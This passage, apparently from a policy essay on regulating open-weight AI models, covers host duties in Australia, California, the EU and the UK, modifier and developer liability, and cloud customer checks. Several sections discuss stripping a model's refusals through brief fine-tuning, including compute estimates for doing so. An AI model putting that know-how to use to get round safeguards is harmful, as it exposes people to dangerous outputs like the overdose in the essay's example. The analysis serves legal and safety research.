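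The study's counts are uncertain because nobody checked the classifier's decisions against human judgements. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results into categories, and it rejected about 30% as irrelevant. Its error rate is unknown, but if 5% of the 11,635 repositories were in the wrong category, that would be about 580 mistakes. That many errors probably wouldn't change the finding that a few accounts make most of the copies, because the largest account is so far ahead of the rest. But they would matter a great deal if a platform used the same classifier to decide what to delete.

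A model without safeguards may also be legal and even harmless. Security researchers use such models to study attacks, and novelists use them to write scenes that ordinary models refuse. Garcia and colleagues classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A law requiring platforms to delete every such model would therefore affect many lawful users, and laws for hosts have mostly been narrower.

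### Australia's standard

Australia has had binding rules for model hosts since 22 December 2024. They apply to "model distribution platforms", which are services that let users upload models and whose purposes include making models available.

The eSafety Commissioner's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), a collection of letters between the regulator and GitHub, sets out a host's duties. The host must have and enforce policies against using its service for the most harmful online material, including child sexual exploitation, support for terrorism, extreme violence and drug-related material. The duties concerning models are narrower. The host's terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The host must also take appropriate action on a model once it becomes aware that someone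 has used it to make either kind. Finally, it must offer a way to report problems, investigate complaints promptly and tell complainants the outcome.

An earlier draft of the standard would have required model hosts to invest in safety technology, assess how their design could reduce risks, and set up internal reporting arrangements for their safety staff. The regulator dropped these duties for model hosts after consultation, partly because of feedback that some were "disproportionate and infeasible", according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024).

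GitHub's response to the remaining rules shows how hard it can be to define a host. In May 2025 it told the regulator that distributing models was not one of its purposes. It blocks ordinary files larger than about 100 megabytes, and its separate service for large files has limits of two to five gigabytes. The regulator replied that a service only had to allow uploads to count as a host, even if it was poorly suited to them, and that users could split a model into several files. The regulator has the better argument, because a small model with three billion parameters takes up about 1.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter and would fit in the large-file service without being split.

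GitHub's other objection is more convincing. GitHub doesn't run the models that users upload, so it can't see how people misuse them and doubted that it could enforce many of the required policies. That is a good reason not to make hosts monitor use, but they can still act on complaints.

In the letters, the regulator also cited research indicating that people had used the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to create child abuse imagery, and that its training data had included such imagery. The regulator wrote that the original model might have been removed from GitHub, but that an identical or nearly identical one was still there.

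After warnings from the regulator, Hugging Face chose to add a term requiring account holders to reduce the risk that people will use their models to create child exploitation or pro-terror material. The clause quoted by ConductAtlas closely follows the wording of the Australian standard. If Hugging Face learns that an uploader has broken this term and does nothing, the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

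This duty meets most of the conditions for enforceability. The regulator knows who has the duty, a platform with Australian users has a reason to cooperate, and a complainant can keep a record of what the platform did. There is less evidence that the duty reduces abuse. The eSafety Commissioner reported that the provider of three "nudify" services, which received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, had withdrawn from the country. But that provider ran apps rather than a site for downloading models, and the regulator gave no figures for models removed from Hugging Face.

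### California's hosting duty

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of systems that generate pictures, video or sound to add a hidden label to their output, where technically feasible. The label gives the developer, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The Act doesn't require labels on text, so it has little bearing on the language models that Garcia and colleagues studied.

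In October 2025, California extended its AI Transparency Act to hosting platforms through AB 853. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), from 1 January 2027 a platform must not "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't add the required labels. The duty covers any website or app from which Californians can download a generative model's weights or source code, whether or not they pay. It has no minimum size threshold, so it applies to a university's download page as well as to Hugging Face.

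The same law requires social media and other platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect these labels and show the information to users. If people can freely download generators that don't add labels, much of the fake content will have no labels to detect.

SB 1000, which California enacted on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect, greatly widened the reach of the hosting duty without changing its wording. Previously, only developers of systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users had to add labels. The enacted text, available from CalMatters (2026), removes that threshold. A hobbyist who publishes an image model for a few hundred people now has to make it add labels, so a platform that knowingly hosts a version that doesn't will break the law too.

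A platform's liability depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which the Act doesn't define. California's criminal code uses it to mean knowing the relevant facts, whether or not the person knows that the conduct is illegal. If a court adopted that meaning, a platform would break the law by continuing to offer a model that it knew added no labels.

Suppose a researcher sends Hugging Face a hundred images from a model, with test results showing that none has a label. If Hugging Face reads the message and leaves the model up, it will have trouble denying that it knew about the missing labels. The case is harder if the uploader mentions them on the model's page but no employee has read the page. If nobody complains and the platform never tests the model, it probably doesn't know, unless a court decides that it deliberately avoided finding out.

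The Act therefore gives platforms a reason not to test the models they host, since a test could give them the knowledge that makes them liable. Lawmakers could have avoided this by requiring platforms to accept detailed complaints and review them by a deadline. As it is, a cautious platform might block downloads from California, or might make uploaders declare that their models add labels, which is easy but proves little.

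A platform may not know whether a model is legal even after testing it. The label has to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis written while the bill was before the legislature, notes that screenshots and file compression can strip watermarks fairly easily. With open weights, a user may also be able to stop the system adding labels. A developer could therefore argue that no lasting label is feasible for an open-weight model. If a court accepted this, the labelling duty would have very little effect on these models, but if it didn't, many developers would have no lawful way to publish them in California.

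The penalty for hosts is modest. Anyone who violates the Act is liable for $5,000 per violation, and the state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty and legal costs. Each day counts as a separate violation for developers, so 30 days would cost $150,000, but the provision on daily violations doesn't mention hosting platforms. If each model counts as one violation, a platform that knowingly hosted a noncompliant model for 30 days would owe $5,000, and one that hosted a thousand such models would owe $5 million. The Act doesn't settle whether each download might count as a violation instead, which would make the penalty far larger for popular models.

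### The dispute over revoking licences

The original Act also tried to control copies through licences. If a developer knew that a licensee had removed a system's ability to add labels, it had to revoke the licence, and the licensee had to stop using the system. An early draft of SB 1000 would have kept this rule and given the developer 72 hours to act.

GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected to the draft in June 2026. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, so a developer that uses one can't later withdraw it from a person who breaks a California law. Businesses build on open-source software partly because they know nobody can revoke their permission to use it.

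In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, called this objection misleading. Kühn argued that permissive licences such as MIT let distributors add their own terms. Other licences, such as the GPL, end automatically when someone breaks their conditions, and forbid passing on software if another legal obligation makes it impossible to follow the licence. Kühn also argued that the AI systems in wide use aren't truly open-source, and noted that GitHub hadn't named any that the law would affect.

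As Kühn notes, a developer can write different terms for its next model. But that doesn't help if it has already released weights under Apache 2.0, which expressly describes its copyright grant as irrevocable. Black Forest Labs released an image model, FLUX.1 [schnell], under Apache 2.0, so its users have this irrevocable permission whether or not the model counts as fully open-source.

The legislature changed the rule before passing the bill. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new procedure:

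1. The developer tells licensees about their duties when it grants the licence.
2. If it learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and to report back.
4. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it has done neither, the developer reports it to the attorney general.

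A developer that uses an irrevocable licence can now comply by sending a notice, which resolves most of the conflict. The licensee must still repair the system or stop using it, but under the Act rather than the licence. California no longer requires developers to revoke licences, so it relies less on private terms than before.

The new procedure still won't reach many modifiers, because developers don't have to look for violations and can't send a notice to an anonymous account with no contact details. It also isn't linked to the hosting duty. A developer may have to report a licensee to the attorney general, but the Act doesn't require anyone to tell the platform that hosts the licensee's version. Until somebody does, the platform can keep offering that version without knowing that anything is wrong. A requirement to copy the notice to the platform would be a simple improvement.

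### Liability in the EU, the US and the UK

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it does know. It must let people submit notices of such material electronically. A notice counts as knowledge if it is detailed enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a thorough legal analysis. The host must also give the uploader reasons for a removal, and all but the smallest platforms must offer an internal appeal. Governments can't make hosts monitor everything they store.

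This procedure helps only if the model is illegal under some other law, which is often unclear. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Under that reasoning, a songwriter could send a host a notice about the weights themselves. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the pictures in its training data, so a photographer relying on that ruling would have to complain about particular outputs, which the host doesn't store.

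American law protects hosts much more. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided, even if the platform knows about it. Model weights that a user uploads probably count as such information. The protection doesn't cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so a platform that knowingly distributed illegal abuse images inside a training dataset could still face prosecution.

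Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, so a platform could use it to challenge California's hosting duty. California would probably answer that it is regulating the distribution of a faulty product rather than the publication of speech. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, because Snap had designed the filter. But Hugging Face doesn't design the models that users upload, and deciding whether to keep them online looks a lot like a publisher's decision. The platform seems to have the stronger argument, though no court appears to have ruled on this duty.

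The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. The Act covers real and AI-generated images but not the models that produce them, so a model can remain available even after a victim has had the images it made removed.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence would cover a model that someone has trained specifically to produce such images, but not a general image generator that criminals misuse. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the Australian regulator asked GitHub about, would probably not be covered in its original form.

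| Rule | When a host has a problem | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Australian standard | It knows people have used a model for child exploitation or pro-terror material and takes no appropriate action | A$49.5 million |
| California, from January 2027 | It knowingly offers a model that doesn't add required labels | $5,000 per violation |
| EU Digital Services Act | It learns that a model is illegal and doesn't act quickly, or it doesn't follow the notice procedure | 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act, plus any liability under other laws |
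| British bill, as introduced | It supplies a model made or adapted to produce child abuse images | Five years in prison |

The British approach gives hosts a clear reason to remove the worst models without restricting general-purpose ones. But it is hard to prove what a model does, because a moderator who tests it by generating an abuse image may commit a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations carry out such tests. Without such tests, a host has to infer a model's purpose from its name, description and training data, all of which a careful criminal can disguise.

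### Pressure from payment companies

Commercial pressure can also lead platforms to remove models. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. Many users had made pornography with such models without the consent of the people depicted. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai acted because of pressure from the companies that process its card payments.

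A payment processor can threaten to stop handling a business's payments without going to court or showing that a model is illegal, and a business that depends on card payments has little choice but to comply. This pressure got models that copied women's faces off Civitai without a lawsuit, which the women might not have been able to afford.

But the people affected have no say in the decision. A processor has a contract with the platform, not the uploaders, so it doesn't have to hear from them or give them reasons. A broad ban also covers models that an actor has agreed to and models made for political satire. A processor has little reason to make exceptions for these, because any one model earns it almost nothing and could seriously damage its reputation.

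The ban also moved many of the models instead of eliminating them. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before removing their files. Users organised on the messaging service Discord to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The payment companies' threat had influenced only Civitai, the site it targeted.

Regulators could keep some of the speed of pressure from payment companies and still give uploaders a fair hearing. A platform could hide a model of a real person as soon as that person complained, then give the uploader a week to show consent or another lawful reason before deleting it. The EU already requires hosts to explain removals made under their own rules, even if a payment company pushed for those rules. An uploader in Paris could therefore demand an explanation from Civitai, but not from the payment company.

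## Responsibility of those who modify and deploy models

Taking a model down doesn't help someone it has already injured. She needs to know who must compensate her, which can be hard to determine when one party trained the model, another modified it and a third built it into a product.

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that refuses to answer questions about doses of medicine. A hobbyist retrains it to answer them and uploads the new version to a hosting platform. A start-up downloads that version and builds a health app with it. A woman follows the app's advice to take three times the safe dose of a painkiller and suffers permanent liver damage.

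In a case like this, regulators can require someone to assess the changed model before patients use it, and courts can order someone to pay damages afterwards.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, normally the developer. Under the Act, modifying an existing model can create a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much someone must change before they become a provider too. In PPC Land's (2025) copy of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the usual sign of a significant enough modification is that it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

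If the model in the example took 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, every token of extra training takes about 6 × (5 × 10^10), or 3 × 10^11, operations. A modifier would have to train it on about 11 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

The hobbyist needs far fewer operations. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Going through 50 examples of 1,000 tokens each ten times would mean training on 500,000 tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^17 operations, about one 22-millionth of the threshold.

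| Modification | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with 50 examples | 1.5 × 10^17 | 0.000005% |
| Training on 10 billion tokens of medical text | 3 × 10^21 | 0.1% |
| Spending $1 million on computing | About 7 × 10^23 | About 20% |

The last row assumes that a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At those rates, an attacker could spend $1 million, the budget OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss, and still not count as a provider.

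The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more computing on a large model than on a small one, and a fixed number would treat their modifiers unequally. It also expected anyone who used that much computing to have changed the model in ways regulators and customers should know about. This makes sense for a company that adds new abilities to a model. But removing a safeguard takes very little computing, so a modifier can do it without reaching the threshold.

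The European Commission knows that the rule covers few modifiers. Its guidelines describe the criterion as mainly forward-looking, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A modifier who does become a provider has fairly light duties, which cover only the changes and the new training data. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

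Under this rule, a developer that keeps its training figures secret can create legal duties for people who build on its work. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training used, the threshold for a model without systemic risk falls to a third of 10^23 operations. If the model was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, a modifier who knows that figure can use up to 3 × 10^24 before the duties apply, about 90 times as many as one who has neither the figure nor an estimate.

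### Who is responsible below the threshold?

The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) interprets the guidelines as leaving the original provider responsible for others' smaller modifications, unless the modifier puts the model on the market under their own name or trademark. That exception could make more modifiers responsible than the computing test does, since they often rename their models.

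It makes some sense to leave responsibility for small changes with the original provider. The Commission justified putting duties on heavy modifiers by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes affect systemic risk. But a provider can easily foresee that somebody will remove its model's refusals, so if the model has systemic risk, the provider should include this in its risk assessment before release. If the model falls below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act doesn't require anyone to assess the version without refusals. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also reports doubts about whether some modified models are regulated at all, because the guidelines don't clearly define a model.

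The AI Office could still try to reach a modifier who uses little computing power. The guidelines aren't binding, and the one-third test is only an indication of whether a change is significant. The office could argue that removing the safeguards from a very dangerous model significantly changes its systemic risk, however few examples it takes. A newer set of answers from the office, summarised in the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, links responsibility to the level of modification and to operational control over the result. It also says the office prefers technical discussions with companies to formal enforcement, an approach better suited to an identifiable company such as Mistral than to an anonymous account on Hugging Face.

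A better test would be based on what a modification does. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) suggests asking how far the model's behaviour has changed and whether someone has adapted it for a high-risk use. A regulator could give the original and modified models the same few hundred dangerous requests. If the original refuses 95% and the modified model refuses 2%, the change is significant. But this test would turn more than a thousand hobbyists into regulated providers, and most of them have no staff, lawyers or testing equipment.

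Modifiers are numerous and varied, and they may know too little about the original model to test their changes properly. The original developer knows more but can't predict every change. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) discuss this dilemma and recommend guidance for both groups, along with rules that make original developers reduce the risks of modification. They would regulate modifiers directly only if modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

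The EU has also begun to regulate some harmful uses regardless of how much computation is involved. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, and deployers who use a system to make such images. Someone who removes an image generator's safeguards and offers it as an app could break this law, even if the retraining took only a few minutes. It is less clear whether the ban covers a modifier who only uploads the weights, because a file of weights may not count as a "system".

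Deployers will have more duties when the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses take effect in December 2027. Teichmann explains that organisations using high-risk systems must have people oversee them, monitor their performance and keep their logs for at least six months. These logs could help an injured person show what a system told her.

### A negligence claim against all four

None of these rules provides compensation for the woman with liver damage. In the United States, she would probably sue for negligence. As Lawfare explains, she would have to show that a defendant probably owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her injury. The details vary by state.

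The start-up is the easiest party for her to sue. It chose a version of the model without refusals, offered it to patients and could have tested it first. Some scholars judge negligence with a formula that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes as debated. Under it, a defendant is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of avoiding it. If the app had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $2 million injury, the expected loss was $20,000. The start-up was therefore negligent under the formula if it could have paid a pharmacist $5,000 to find the problem and didn't.

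The start-up's position is worse if the model's page included a warning that someone had removed the refusals. Nobel and colleagues propose a "duty to inquire" that grows with the danger of the intended use and the ease of finding information. Under their proposal, a company that ignored a clear warning in a model card would face greater liability. They don't want every user to carry out a technical audit, which would discourage people from using open models. The proposal suits this case well, since reading a model card takes a few minutes and the start-up was giving medical advice.

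The hobbyist directly controlled the change that mattered, and open weights make its effect unusually easy to prove. An expert can put the woman's question to both the original model and the hobbyist's version. If the original refuses to answer and the hobbyist's version recommends the dangerous dose, the change made the difference. If both recommend it, the change probably didn't cause her injury. Proving that the hobbyist was careless is harder, because someone who made the model for novelists and clearly labelled it unsafe for medical advice might have taken reasonable care.

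Researchers have published ways to remove safeguards since 2023, so a developer can't credibly claim to be surprised when someone does so. An article in Lawfare argues that developers owe a duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably endanger, and that this duty covers the decision to release a model. A 2024 report on tort law, quoted by barnoldlaw (2024), suggests that developers should release systems in ways that minimise the chance that others will remove the safeguards.

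But the developer has a good argument that the hobbyist's deliberate act broke the chain of causation between the release and the injury. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that developers will say the same about users who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. American courts sometimes reject this defence, particularly if the risk of someone else's misconduct is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Even then, the woman has to say what the developer should have done differently. Nobody knows how to build refusals that reliably survive retraining, so she may have to argue that the developer should never have published the weights. A court might well accept that argument about a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it is unlikely to accept it about one whose main danger was bad advice on painkillers.

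The platform is the least promising defendant. US law probably protects it from liability for files that users upload, and it had little reason to single out this file among millions before anyone complained.

If more than one defendant is liable, the court has to divide the fault among them. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that courts could treat harmful outputs as foreseeable in general, even if nobody could have predicted the specific one, but argues that this doesn't settle each party's share of the fault. The division can greatly affect how much the victim recovers. Suppose a jury awards her $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the start-up, 30% to the hobbyist and 10% to the developer. In a state where defendants pay only their own shares, she loses $300,000 if nobody can find the hobbyist. If the state instead lets her collect the full award from any defendant, the start-up or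 the developer bears that loss.

Scholars disagree about how much to expect from these lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is sceptical of using negligence law, in which judges and juries set the standard of care, to police harm that a developer's customers cause to others. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law with qualifications, and points out that it will largely govern model releases until legislatures pass stronger rules. Courts can adapt negligence law to new technology, but they usually do so years after the injury.

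An American product liability claim would probably raise similar questions. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists the three kinds of defect as manufacturing errors, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Manufacturing errors hardly apply to weights, because every copy is the same. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, under influential guidance published in 1998, judges should assess designs by weighing risks against benefits, which is closer to negligence than to liability without fault.

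### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Injured Europeans will soon have a stronger claim. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. They would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect injured them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so.

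The start-up counts as the app's manufacturer and is liable for defective components that it built in, including the model. It can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the hobbyist, because the directive doesn't allow reductions for a third party's actions. If several parties are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can divide the cost among themselves.

The start-up's best defence may be that the app only gave her information. The directive's preamble, reproduced by Lexaris, says that information isn't a product. The EU's highest court applied a similar distinction in 2021, when it held that a newspaper was not a defective product for wrongly telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But the same preamble says that courts should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The woman can also argue that her complaint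 is about the software, which, unlike a newspaper, could have refused to answer and should have. Her argument seems stronger, though courts have yet to test it.

Modifiers fall under the directive more easily than under the AI Act. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't set a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a hazard or increases the risk. The amount of computing used doesn't matter, so training on 50 examples could be enough.

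However, this definition could unfairly benefit the hobbyist if the developer was careful. If the developer wrote in its risk assessment that people would remove the refusals, the hobbyist could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore was not substantial. A court could avoid this result by finding that the hobbyist had developed a new product, which would also make the hobbyist a manufacturer.

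The original developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which the directive defines to include authorising or consenting to someone else's modification. An Apache 2.0 licence authorises everyone to modify a model, so a claimant could argue that every derivative remains within the developer's control. The developer would reply that permitting modifications is different from controlling them. That is the more natural reading, but if a court disagreed, a developer with many derivatives could owe large damages.

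A distributor is liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. This applies to online platforms only if they let consumers buy from traders and, broadly, appear to be the seller themselves. A site that offers free downloads probably doesn't meet those conditions.

The directive also does little for victims of cyberattacks. It lets only individuals claim compensation, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to their private property or data, so a hospital that loses its records to ransomware can't use it.

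### The exclusion for non-commercial software

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. The exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research, according to the preamble quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. Nobel and colleagues approve of it because a company that builds the software into a commercial product remains liable for its defects.

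In the example, the exclusion probably protects the hobbyist, who gave the model away and earned nothing from it. The start-up still has to pay. This works reasonably well for compensation, since a start-up is more likely than a hobbyist to have money or insurance. It does less to prevent harm, because the person who removed the refusals is not liable under the directive.

Large developers would have more trouble using the exclusion. Giving software away can still be a commercial activity, and IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) notes that this is sometimes the case when it is supplied in exchange for personal data. Alibaba gives away Qwen models and sells cloud services to run them on, which looks commercial. The preamble also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, but many open-weight releases leave out the training code.

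### Atkinson's exemption and the Manhattan Institute's safe harbour

Some legal scholars think open developers already get too much sympathy. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi compares the assumption that these developers are immune from lawsuits to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from claims by people they had harmed. A soup kitchen that serves contaminated food is not excused from liability because the food was free.

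In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) makes the fullest case that open developers should obey the same laws as closed ones. He was in-house counsel at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases open models. He focuses mostly on copyright, privacy and contracts. He argues that if a model contains a memorised copy of a novel, each download probably distributes that novel, and that the developer's inability to recall the copies is no defence.

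He would allow an exemption for scientific research if an institution met four conditions:

- It is a non-profit.
- Its main purpose is research rather than product development.
- It releases its work only for non-commercial use, under licences that require people to share derivatives on the same terms.
- It gives access only to verified researchers.

Others could apply to a democratic body for an exemption. Atkinson would also require hosting platforms to demand full documentation and to remove material if the uploader didn't fix legal problems.

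The last of the four conditions is the most restrictive, because a model that only verified researchers can download is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. Qwen3.8-27B would fail all four conditions, and even a university that published its weights for everyone would fail one. Atkinson accepts that his approach could make open development prohibitively expensive, and thinks supporters of open development haven't shown that its benefits justify an exemption. His position is consistent but gives little weight to the small firms and poorer countries that rely on free models.

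The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a safe harbour with almost the opposite condition. Leading American companies want protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. The institute would give this protection to companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

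Atkinson would exempt researchers who restrict access, while the Manhattan Institute would protect companies that widen it. The institute's proposal covers only antitrust claims, so it would not help a developer sued by an injured person. Its useful feature is the independent evaluation, which would take place while the company could still withhold the weights. But a company trying to meet a release schedule and keep its legal protection might push the evaluator to approve the model.

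The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends shielding developers from liability for injuries, with protection that varies with risk. Nobel and colleagues would give small organisations and universities protection in proportion to their resources, and hold open developers to standards no stricter than those for closed ones. A shield would be easier to justify if the public got something in return. For example, a legislature could protect a developer from some negligence claims if it had tested its model before release by retraining it for malicious purposes, and had published the results. Few developers do this now, and a shield would encourage more of them to do it.

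### Should duties follow knowledge and control?

Many proposals rest on the idea that people should answer for what they know about and can control. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) uses California's Digital Age Assurance Act as an example. The 2025 law requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and to give apps an age range. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers maintain many versions of the open-source system Linux, and some versions have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code.

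California's legislators responded with AB 1856. It applies the duty only to complete consumer products and exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater argues that the age rules can still work where companies have the necessary systems and relationships with users.

The revision fixed a problem, but the exemption depends on the licence rather than on how much control the developer has. On the wording Slater describes, a large company that ran user accounts could publish its operating system under such a licence and avoid a duty it could easily perform. The same wording would do more damage in a law on AI testing. Alibaba would not have to test Qwen3.8-27B, because Apache 2.0 lets people modify it, even though Alibaba had complete control of the model until it published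 the weights.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, bases an organisation's duties on its role. It largely excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and creates a lighter set of duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain vulnerabilities, all of which it can do without knowing who uses its software. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules.

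A non-profit that maintains an open-weight model could play a similar role. It could collect reports of dangerous behaviour, warn known users and publish corrected versions. However, nobody would have to install the corrections, so stewardship would mainly help deployers who are already trying to be careful.

Knowledge and control also change over time. Teichmann explains that the AI Act relaxes some duties for open models because the developer gives up control over later use. That is a good reason not to make the developer monitor strangers' computers, but it doesn't excuse carelessness before release, when the developer still had control. In a post on dri.es, Buytaert notes that many American states let victims sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer who later hurt someone. The bar couldn't control what the customer did later, but it could have stopped serving. The comparison isn't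 perfect, since a developer, unlike a bartender, can't see who it is serving. But a developer can measure how dangerous the model becomes after retraining.

A law based only on what people actually know would also reward them for not finding out, as California's rule for hosting platforms may do. It would be better to hold each party responsible for what it could have discovered with reasonable effort. For the start-up, that means reading the model card and testing the app. For the hobbyist, it might mean labelling the model honestly. Zhang, in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, goes further, arguing that the law wrongly treats retraining as ordinary use when it can change a model's risks and the limits on its behaviour. That description fits the hobbyist's work well, but a court can't apply any rule to the hobbyist without first finding them.

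### Modifiers with no name or no money

Suppose a hobbyist has €5,000 in savings and causes €1 million of harm. A court can order payment of the full amount, but the victim will get at most €5,000. If the hobbyist also has only a 1 in 10 chance of being identified, their expected loss is €500. Raising the damages to €10 million wouldn't change this, because the hobbyist has no more to lose. Gomes makes the related point that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse.

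Criminal law can deter people who have no money, because they can still be sent to prison, but it doesn't help if the police can't identify them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can verify the identity of people who download a model and still keep the open-source exemption, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country. The developer would then know who took the first copies, but once one of those people uploaded the model elsewhere, others could get it without a check.

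The victim may still recover money from someone else. Under the EU directive, the woman with liver damage can claim full compensation from the start-up. If the start-up is bankrupt, the directive allows governments to pay her from a compensation scheme, preferably one that doesn't use public money, but doesn't require them to set one up. A levy on commercial developers could fund such a scheme, although careful companies would then pay for harm caused by other people's carelessness.

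Making the start-up pay in full also affects the hobbyist indirectly. A business liable for every defect in its product has a reason to avoid models from anonymous accounts, and an insurer may refuse to cover it if it uses one. Derivatives without safeguards would then be harder to use in commercial products. This would do little to deter someone who runs the same file at home for a criminal purpose, because they have no insurer and wouldn't care about the model's reputation.

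## Checks by cloud and data-centre operators

Someone who runs a model at home has no cloud account for an operator to close, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about three terabytes, is far too large for a home computer. Holding it in memory takes at least 22 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, so in practice a user would rent three eight-chip machines. At $2 an hour per chip, renting all 24 chips costs about $35,000 a month. Buying them would cost roughly $1 million, so most users of a model this size rent the chips or pay a cloud operator to run it.

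Governments can still oversee large models after release through the companies that own the chips. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on biological risks, mentions cloud-hosted models as a possible exception to the lack of monitoring.

Retraining needs the same chips, but sometimes only briefly. In the earlier example, removing a model's refusals with 50 training examples took 1.5 × 10^17 operations, which is about six minutes of work for one chip at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The attacker still has to rent enough chips to hold the model. The $1 million attack that OpenAI simulated would use 500,000 chip-hours, enough to keep 500 chips busy for six weeks. An operator could easily notice a customer like that, but would probably miss a job that lasted a few minutes.

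### How a customer check works

A know-your-customer check is a duty to verify who a customer is before or while serving them. Banks have done this for decades. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar checks on the foreign customers of American cloud operators. The Biden administration never finalised the proposal, but it shows what the work would involve:

1. The operator collects the customer's name, address, email, phone number and source of payment, along with the internet addresses that the customer connects from. If the customer is a company, the operator also asks who owns it.
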